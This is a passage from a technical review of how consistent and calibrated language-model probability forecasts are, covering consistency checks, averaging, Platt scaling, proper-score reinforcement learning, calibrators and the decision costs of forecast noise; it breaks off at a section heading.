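General ability could explain the correlations without any direct link between consistency and accuracy. A more capable model may reason more carefully about probabilities and also know more about the world. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* accepts that this explains part of the result. For comparison, the paper also correlates the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Inconsistency across all ten checks had a somewhat stronger correlation with Brier scores, at 0.62 to 0.85 on the platform questions and 0.49 to 0.66 on the news questions, depending on the measure.

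The same explanation could apply to the rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across the 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. But greater ability doesn't improve every kind of consistency. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that when one statement was a specific fact and another was a broader consequence of it, smaller models were more likely than larger ones to give the broader statement the higher probability, as logic requires.

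A better test would keep the model the same and vary only its consistency. In a preliminary experiment, Oesterheld had models rate critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual questions, along with 398 lightly reworded versions. He divided each model's inconsistency by how much its ratings varied overall, because a model that rates everything the same would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

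Across 32 models, with one extreme case removed, inconsistency and poor judgment had a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was 0.24 across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, and close to zero across 105 combinations for Claude Haiku 3. Measurement error probably weakened these correlations, and the task was rating critiques, which differs from forecasting. Even so, a correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in judgment, so it would be a poor way to choose between prompts for the same model.

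### Forcing forecasts to agree

If inconsistency causes inaccuracy, removing the contradictions should improve the forecasts. "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tests this with a procedure called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model the original question and some related ones, treats the answers as market prices, and finds the consistent prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit. The new price for the original question becomes the forecast. For a question and its paraphrase, the result is the average of the two answers in log odds.

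One round of the procedure doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The procedure averages the first answer with the second and the second with the third, so the first two become about 55% and 65% and still disagree. The researchers therefore applied the procedure to its own results, up to four times. Repeating it with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question, even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only three of the checks.

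The table shows the results on news questions, with inconsistency measured by the average guaranteed profit.

| GPT-4o-mini forecasts | Negation | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Adjusted for negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Adjusted for paraphrase, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
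| Adjusted for expected evidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated contradictions of that kind, but it doubled inconsistency on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two adjustments improved the Brier score slightly. The researchers concluded that the procedure did not reliably improve accuracy or performance on the other checks. The small gains may have come from combining several answers, which reduces noise even if consistency itself has no effect on accuracy.

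The newer paper *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions and found that contradictions remained common. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). The researchers tried two ways of removing every contradiction. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts made the Brier score 4% worse, while calculating and applying the smallest adjustment that would make them consistent improved it by about 3%.

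The second method is mathematically guaranteed to reduce the total squared error. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. Winning by at least 5 can't be more likely than winning by at least 1, and the smallest adjustment that fixes this makes both probabilities 45%. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors for every possible result.

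| Result | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5 points | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1 point but less than 5 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Wins by less than 1 point, or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Moving an inconsistent forecast to the nearest coherent one improves the total score whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, coherent forecasts form a convex shape (one without dents) that includes every possible result, so this move brings the forecast closer to every result.

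However, the guaranteed gain here is only 0.005 in total across the two forecasts. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the adjustment made it worse. The adjustment therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast for either question alone.

The study's published scores show how this can happen with real questions. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the same questions in negated form. Suppose someone averaged each original forecast with the one implied by its negation. The resulting score would be the average of the two Brier scores minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts, or

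0.164 − 0.047/4 = 0.152.

Averaging each forecast with the probability implied by the answer to the negated question would remove every contradiction between the two, yet accuracy on the original questions would stay the same. The answers to the negated questions are less accurate, so they add back the error that averaging removes. Poor answers to negated questions might also explain why the negation adjustment made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts less accurate.

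Accuracy can also improve with little change in consistency. When GPT-5.1 was given its forecasts for all the related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, its new forecasts had a 6% better Brier score. Yet violations of the rule that broader events can't be less likely than narrower ones fell by only 2%. When the researchers trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts, rewarding it for consistency made no detectable difference to its accuracy.

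### Probability words

Two 2026 studies found that models can use words such as "likely" and "unlikely" consistently but inaccurately. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, most of them small, sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

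In this study, consistency means choosing the same phrase when asked again, which is a form of stability. Calibration means using stronger phrases when the supplied numbers are higher, so it doesn't measure whether forecasts match outcomes. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency on both tasks. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models tended to choose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the estimates were spread. GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by variance, so the low scores are partly due to the method. Raising the temperature made most models less consistent but slightly better calibrated.

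In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 words and phrases. The models' probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96% on average, closer to 100% than the 85% found in earlier surveys of people, so by this measure the models were more consistent. But the models put "possible" at about 51%, compared with about 37% for people, and gave most of the other expressions higher probabilities than people do. A forecast in words can therefore mislead readers even if the model uses those words consistently.

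The researchers also had models convert a number into a word and, in a separate request, convert the word back into a number. The leading models usually returned to roughly the original number, but a few models did no better than chance. Even a perfect score would show only that a model is self-consistent. A model that used "unlikely" for 45% in both directions would pass, although most readers would take the word to mean a much lower probability.

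### Contradictions as a warning

Consistency may be more useful for finding a model's weaker answers than for ranking different models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on problems with exact answers. In one, three news sources with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The models estimated the chance of closure and, in separate requests, the chance that one of the sources was careful and the chance of closure if it was careful or careless. These answers should fit together in the same way as in the expected evidence check. The correct ones do:

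0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from the combination of their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 100%, so those checks revealed little difference between the models on these problems.

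Within every model, larger contradictions were associated with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Direct answers that strongly contradicted the model's other answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those that fitted them closely. Differences in ability between models can't explain this, although harder problems might cause both the contradictions and the errors. Part of the relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

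When Gemini 3.8 Flash gave badly contradictory answers, its direct answer was usually worse than its combined answer, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the combined answer was usually worse. Across all the problems, every model's combined answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer less than half the time. A large contradiction is therefore a good reason to recheck a forecast, but automatically replacing the direct answer with the combined one would often make the forecast worse.

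Inconsistency can also be a warning sign in forecasts of events years away. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes a benchmark of 3,000 sets of questions that resolve in or before 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. On this benchmark, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning failed 49% of negation checks and 66% of conditional checks.

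Passing these checks is much weaker evidence of accuracy. It is stronger evidence if the checks include conditional ones, which a forecaster can't pass by always giving 50%, and if nobody has tuned the forecaster to pass them. The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions that resolved within months, and they may not hold over several years. Researchers will be able to test this once the benchmark's questions resolve, by comparing how consistent the forecasters were beforehand with their Brier scores.

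## Whether averaging, recalibration and training make the numbers dependable

Someone who needs a dependable probability can use a fixed procedure instead of relying on one answer from one model. They decide in advance which models to ask, how to word the question, how many times to ask it, and how to combine and adjust the answers. Noise or sensitivity to wording in single answers then matters little, as long as the procedure's final number is stable and calibrated.

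### Sampling across models, wordings and perspectives

One such procedure varies things that shouldn't affect the answer. It puts the question to several models, in several wordings and from several perspectives, such as a policy analyst's and a sceptic's. The user examines the spread of the answers as well as the average. If one wording gives consistently higher numbers, the user can investigate why.

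For a fixed number of requests, averaging answers to different wordings reduces random error more than averaging repeated answers to one wording. Suppose a model's average forecast varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and its repeated answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average of ten answers to one wording is typically off by √(3.5² + 6²/10), or 4.0 points, because all ten share that wording's effect. The average of one answer to each of ten wordings is typically off by √((3.5² + 6²)/10), or 2.2 points. Averaging would not remove a bias toward yes that was present in every wording.

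Errors that different models share also survive averaging. If each of k models has an error with variance v, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging ten models removes about 22% of the variance, and adding more models can never remove more than 25%. With a correlation of 0.25, averaging ten models removes about 68%. A model whose mistakes differ from the others' can therefore improve an average even if it isn't especially accurate.

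Most successful bots in Metaculus tournaments combine several forecasts in some way. pgodzinai, the top performer in the last quarter of 2024, made three forecasts with GPT-4o and five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a synthesis of Metaculus' own research, reports that 86% of the winners in fall 2025 combined several forecasts. Winners also made about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the other bots, though they may have differed in other ways too. The synthesis gives less support to varying the perspective, since using multiple personalities brought little or no improvement in two small Metaculus tests. Metaculus' 274-bot team also did poorly, so adding more bots isn't always better.

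Averaging a model's forecasts mainly removes noise, along with wording effects if the question is worded in different ways. It improves calibration much less. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) averaged ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B on each of 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The Brier score improved from 0.158 to 0.143, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.111 to 0.097.

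### Averaging probabilities or odds

The usual way to combine probabilities is to take their mean. The main alternative is to average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. If one run gives a rate cut a 50% chance and another gives it 90%, the mean is 70%. The odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts more weight. That helps if an extreme forecast reflects decisive news that the other runs missed, but hurts if it reflects a mistake. Averaging forecasts of 99.9% and 50% this way gives 97%, and a single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0% unless another is 100%. Many bot makers therefore cap their forecasts. Among the fall 2025 winners, those who did so tended to score higher.

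The choice of average has made little difference. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that averaging log-odds worked slightly better than ordinary averaging. On 498 ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts, 0.1138 for the median and 0.1142 for a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest.

### Why an average can be too cautious

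Suppose two analysts both start by giving a rate cut a 50% chance. One then sees a weak inflation report and the other a weak jobs report. Either report alone triples the odds of a cut, so each analyst says 75%. If the reports are independent evidence, someone who had read both would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%, but both kinds of average give 75%.

Each analyst is well calibrated, but their average is underconfident because it reflects only one report's worth of evidence. Multiplying the average log-odds by 2, which forecasters call extremising, recovers the 90%. If both analysts had read the same report, 75% would have been right, and extremising would have made the forecast overconfident. The right multiplier therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Ten runs of one model share everything it learned in training and often find the same articles, so they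 may need less extremising than ten people with different sources.

Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction if the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose the two analysts start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each sees a different report that triples the odds, and says 25%. The two reports together would justify 50%. But doubling the log-odds of 25% gives 10%, because the formula pushes forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the starting point.

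### Platt scaling

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can estimate the correction from that record. Platt scaling, applied to log-odds, is

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b,

where p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the record. If b is zero, the formula is equivalent to

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

When a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With a = √3, or about 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. A value below 1 moves forecasts toward 50%, so with a = 0.5, 70% becomes 60%. The term b multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which can correct a general lean toward yes or no.

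Correcting a 70% forecast outward improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the old forecast and the new one. If they happen less often, the correction makes the score worse.

*AIA Forecaster* argues that models' probabilities need correcting toward 0% or 100% because the models hedge. In one example, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. It reasoned that the chance was above 99% because the record had stood for 14 years, but answered 97% to allow for unlikely events. Dai and colleagues found overconfidence instead in the models they tested. The direction of the correction therefore has to be based on how the particular system's past forecasts turned out.

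When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found no clear overall gain for an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't add resolution, and it can make contradictions worse. If a model gives 62% to a rate cut and 55% to no cut, scaling with a = √3 turns these into 70% and 59%, which raises the excess over 100% from 17 points to 29. Scaling can also make coherent forecasts incoherent. With the same a, three exclusive outcomes at 50%, 30% and 20% become 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to only 77%. Forecasts for exclusive outcomes therefore need to be corrected jointly or rescaled afterwards.

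### What each part of the AIA Forecaster adds

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, combines most of these methods. Ten agents research a question independently. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among them, searches for facts that might settle them, and revises the average of the agents' forecasts only if it has high confidence in the change. Platt scaling, with the parameter a fixed at √3, produces the final probability. The table shows the scores on the 498 ForecastBench questions.

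| Stage | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten | 0.1140 |
| After the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

The gap between the complete system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Search mattered more than any of these steps. Without search, the system scored 0.1230 before the supervisor and scaling steps.

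The supervisor's benefit is less clear. The paper also gives a score of 0.1076 for scaling the plain average, so the supervisor may add little once the forecasts are scaled. Another supervisor, which read the ten forecasts without searching, scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, partly because it gave outliers too much weight. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tried a method based on the AIA supervisor in a different agent, and that method also did worse than averaging.

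Scaling can improve human forecasts too, so for a fair comparison with superforecasters, the researchers also scaled the superforecasters' median, using the value of a that worked best for it, 1.72. The AIA Forecaster still scored better.

The system did less well against active betting markets. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, its Brier score was 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. An average that gave the system about a third of the weight and the price the rest scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked. The questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so the evidence is weaker than 1,610 independent questions would provide. In a live test on 64 markets, the system had no access to market prices and scored 0.100, against 0.111 for the price, but this difference is too small to distinguish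 from chance.

### Training with a proper score as the reward

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged, but reinforcement learning can change how it forms its forecasts. This kind of training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards, so its effect depends heavily on the choice of reward.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect overconfidence when a model is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model must answer yes or no about events that happen 60% of the time, answering yes every time earns 0.60 on average, while answering yes 60% of the time earns 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Training therefore pushes its probability of answering yes toward 100%.

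*Narrow Decision Models* also describes a reward that avoids the problem, taken from an open imitation of the training behind Jev. This reward subtracts the probability the model gave its answer. Suppose yes is correct 60% of the time and the model answers yes with a probability of 80%. Yes then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, and no earns 0.4 − 0.2, or +0.2. Training lowers the probability of yes until it reaches 60%, where both averages are zero. On average, this has the same effect as reducing the Brier score directly.

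A related method trains a model to answer a question and state its confidence q. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of 0. Forecasting models that state only a probability don't have this problem, because they don't choose an answer.

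The table shows results before and after training on resolved questions. The first two rows come from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, and the rest come from Dai and colleagues. The two studies used different test questions.

| Starting model | Reward | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Brier | 0.110 | 0.057 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
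| GPT-OSS-120B | Logarithmic | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-32B | Logarithmic | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.158 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy and Brier | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.185 | 0.157 |

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tested five proper scores as training rewards on the same 7,076 questions, and training roughly halved the calibration error (ECE) in every case. A reward that puts most of its weight on errors near 50% lowered the ECE only to 0.095. All five rewards favour honest probabilities in theory, but they differ in how strongly they correct a model at different parts of the probability scale, so limited training leads to different results. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so small gaps between rewards may be chance.

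An earlier study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a much smaller model on Polymarket questions. The average of seven runs had an ECE of 0.062 and a Brier score of 0.190. It was more accurate than OpenAI's o1 but much less accurate than the market, which had a Brier score of 0.151. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that this model received information that someone else had collected, so the training couldn't improve its searches.

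In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent built on GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence as well as to forecast. It forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, and could read only articles published by the date of each forecast. On new events from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Treating all outcomes as equally likely scored 0.771, because the questions can have many outcomes and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. On a separate benchmark, FutureX, the agent's score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. Tests that combined the evidence found by the agent before training with the judgment of the trained agent, and vice versa, showed that both searching and forecasting had improved.

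Ye and colleagues also found that a routine step in training can spoil a proper score. A popular method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around 90% for events that really happen 80% of the time. Near 90%, a small change in the forecast changes the Brier score nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. These large penalties should pull the forecasts down, but the division shrinks them to the size of the small ones. By the paper's formula, the model then learns as if the true chance were

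0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/9) = 97%,

so its forecasts rise when they should fall. In the experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but barely affected how often the top choice was right. A developer who tracked only accuracy could miss the damage.

### Learning from the spread of human forecasts

An event's outcome is weak evidence of how uncertain a forecaster should have been, so Dai and colleagues trained their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator on human forecasts as well as outcomes. The calibrator is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, that takes a question and another model's forecast as input. It produces a distribution over the event's possible probabilities rather than a single corrected number. The mean of the distribution is the new forecast, and the spread shows how uncertain that forecast is.

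The distribution is a mixture of Beta distributions, which are curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean of each is α / (α + β). Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and about 7 percentage points. Because both give the event a 60% chance, a single outcome can't show which is better, but a histogram of human forecasts can. If people's forecasts range from 30% to 90%, the first curve fits better.

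The researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions, rewarding it for a mean that predicted the outcome and a curve that matched the human histogram. The histogram measured a different kind of uncertainty on each platform, since it showed how far forecasters disagreed on Metaculus but how the price had moved over time on Polymarket.

The calibrator lowered the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.027 and their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Platt scaling did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.034 and a Brier score of 0.129. The human forecasts contributed only part of the gain, since a version of the calibrator trained on outcomes alone scored 0.036 and 0.128. For the two Qwen3 models, adding human forecasts improved the ranking of events but left the ECE slightly higher.

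Given only the question, with no forecast to correct, the calibrator had a Brier score of 0.140, better than Claude Sonnet 4's own 0.146. It had apparently learned which kinds of question tend to resolve yes. This lets it change how forecasts rank relative to each other, which Platt scaling can't do.

Dai and colleagues also found that forecasts with a wider spread had larger errors, and that the spread predicted large errors better than the models' stated confidence did. As with the spread of repeated answers, some of this link is automatic, because a Beta distribution with a given α + β is widest when its mean is 50%.

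### Whether the corrections survive a change of questions

Dai and colleagues then applied the same corrections, without refitting them, to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows the ECE on the original platforms and on Kalshi.

| Forecasts | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, uncorrected | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Trained on outcomes | 0.046 | 0.159 |
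| With the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncorrected | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| Trained on outcomes | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| With the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.050 | 0.061 |

On Kalshi, Platt scaling made both models' forecasts worse. Outcome training also made the larger model's forecasts worse, raising its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.258. The calibrator kept most of its advantage, perhaps because it uses the text of each question, while Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 70% forecast. The models had different training data, so the table can't show which method is best. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a comparison that gives outcome training and an external calibrator the same model, data and computing budget.

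A change in the base rate could explain some of the failures. If few of the events in the questions used for fitting happened, the correction will lower forecasts, even on a platform where a larger share of events happen.

Igoe and colleagues' work on biological evidence fits that explanation. They trained a model on two scientific domains and tested it on a third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones did not. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a model that had learned to start from 50% would have started from the correct base rate. On forecasting platforms, the share of questions that resolve yes may not be half.

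*AIA Forecaster* reports a milder case, in which fitting Platt scaling to an older set of forecasting questions improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1104, about half the gain from fitting it to other questions in the same benchmark. The fixed value of √3 did better than the fit to older questions, with a score of 0.1076.

### Penalising contradictions during training

None of these methods directly targets incoherence. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy trained models to avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee the bettor a profit, by adding that profit to the training loss. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the difference between 100% and the sum of the two probabilities. For the same statement posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question, it is half the difference between the two probabilities.

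When the penalty was used alone, a model could satisfy it without being accurate. In an experiment with four training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two runs produced coherent probabilities that no longer matched the facts. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, the model gave everything a probability of 50%, and in the other it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the truth.

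The next experiment, with ten training runs, added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. A later ablation removed the arbitrage penalty but kept the Brier penalty. The figures are the bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked.

| Training | Statement and negation (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
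| Facts, Brier penalty and arbitrage penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone removed more than half of the negation profit, so the arbitrage penalty was not responsible for all of that improvement. But only the arbitrage penalty reduced disagreement between formats. Accuracy on new facts was 85% with all three components and 83% with facts only, so the added coherence did not measurably reduce accuracy.

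Dragonevskiy also tried forcing an untrained model's answers to agree as it answered. This raised accuracy on pairs of statements and negations from 53% to 61%, but lowered it on paraphrases from 50% to 47%. The model was only guessing on the paraphrases, and making two guesses agree doesn't make either more likely to be correct. The test covered 412 statements in all, so the drop is at most 13 answers and could be chance.

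The coherence gained in training carried over to new statements and, in a second family of models, largely carried over to a new way of phrasing negation. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed under the original settings, though a small follow-up found settings that avoided this. All the statements were templates about facts such as capitals and mountain heights, and the probabilities came from the models' answer tokens. Nobody has yet shown that the method makes stated probabilities about future events more coherent.

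### Keeping a running record of the evidence

An agent's forecast can also go wrong because early findings get lost in a long series of search results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests a remedy in which the agent updates a short record after each search. The record contains its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions.

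The study compared agents with and without this record on 400 ForecastBench questions, averaging five runs each time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the record improved the Brier score on market questions from about 0.045 to 0.025. The agent, which had seen the crowd's forecast for these questions, did worse than the crowd without the record and somewhat better with it.

The record also made forecasts vary less between runs. On market questions, the standard deviation across runs fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 10.5 to 3.2 with Gemini 3 Flash. But this explains little of the improvement in the Brier score. When five runs are averaged, noise with a standard deviation of 9.4 points adds only about 0.0018 to the score, less than a tenth of the improvement. Better searches or better use of the crowd's forecast may explain the rest, but the study couldn't separate their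 effects.

The benefit depended on the model and the type of question. GPT-5.4 did no better with the record, and its runs varied slightly more. On questions built from economic and other data, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved slightly and Gemini 3 Flash did not improve.

Even with the record, runs can produce very different probabilities. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four of the five runs left out the crucial detail that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw. The fifth accounted for it and ended at 28%. The average was 57%, and the name did not appear in time.

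## What unstable forecasts do to decisions

In the WorldAtlas example, someone who planned to act if the event was more likely than not would have acted if they used the average of the five runs, but not if they used the run that ended at 28%. The harm from such a disagreement depends on how close the true chance is to the point where the decision changes, and on whether the error varies from run to run or affects every run alike.

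### The cost of crossing a threshold

Suppose a shopkeeper can rent a flood barrier for the winter at a cost of C, and a flood without it would cause a loss of L. If the chance of a flood is p, going without the barrier costs pL on average, so she should rent it when

p > C/L.

If the barrier costs £10,000 and the loss would be £100,000, the threshold is 10%. This assumes that the barrier always works and that she cares only about the average cost.

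Suppose the true chance is 9%, and a model's forecasts average 9% but vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation above the average, so if the forecasts follow a bell curve, about 40% of runs will give a forecast above it and lead her to rent. Her decision is therefore very unstable, but the instability costs her little. When she rents by mistake, she pays £10,000 to avoid an average loss of £9,000, which costs her £1,000, or 0.01L. Averaged over all runs, the noise costs her about £400.

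More generally, let d be the distance between the true chance and the threshold, and s the standard deviation of the noise. The expected cost of noise is

L × d × Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(−d/s) is the chance that a forecast lands on the wrong side of the threshold. A larger distance makes mistakes more expensive but also rarer. The cost is highest when d is about three quarters of s, where it comes to 0.17sL. Noise of 4 points therefore never costs the shopkeeper more than about £680 on average, whatever the true chance.

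An error that every run shares has no such limit. Suppose the question's wording moves every forecast to 20%, so she always rents.

| True chance of a flood | Average cost of noise | Cost when every forecast is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £110 | £9,000 |
| 5% | £530 | £5,000 |
| 9% | £400 | £1,000 |
| 12% | £620 | £0 |
| 20% | £60 | £0 |

When the true chance is below 10%, the shared error costs at least twice as much as the noise, and it costs the most when the barrier is least necessary. Above 10%, the wrong forecast happens to lead to the right advice. Averaging five runs would cut the share of bad advice in the 9% case from 40% to 29%, but it would not reduce the shared error.

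Noise is more dangerous if someone can choose which answer to use. If the true probability of the event is 9%, a manager who wants the barrier and asks the model five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one forecast above 10%.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving a set of forecasting models read-only access to AI companies' code and research notes, and triggering regulation when their forecasts of dangerous events cross a threshold. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) introduces a dashboard that publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September, the four models' estimates of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Whether a 5% threshold on that question triggered regulation would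 depend on which model the regulator used.

### Different advice from the same probability

Many users ask the model what to do instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same advice when the probability is the same in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes, such as whether to put $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. Each had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, which the prompt stated in different ways. A gain framing might give a 60% chance that the investment will work out, and the matching loss framing a 40% chance that it won't.

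Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain at temperature zero. The framing changed the answer in 32% of cases, with large differences between models.

| Model | Answer changed (%) | Switched between yes and no (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 0.0 |
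| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6 | 0.1 |

Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". Most often, a model answered "uncertain" under the gain framing and advised against the action under the loss framing. The framing therefore mainly affected whether a model gave a definite recommendation. "Uncertain" is a defensible answer, because most scenarios don't include enough information about costs and benefits to set a threshold for acting.

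To check that this wasn't noise, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Answers differed in 34% of comparisons between the two framings, but in only 7% of comparisons between repeats of the same framing. GPT-4o-mini was again the most sensitive, changing its answer in 56.5% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.0% against 14.1%), the reverse of their order in the main test. So a model's ranking on one set of prompts is a poor guide to how it will respond to a particular user's question.

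Stating both probabilities in the prompt, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, cut the changes to 6.7% of cases, about the level of noise. Telling the models to ignore the framing still left changes in 22.8% of cases.

### Choosing between policies

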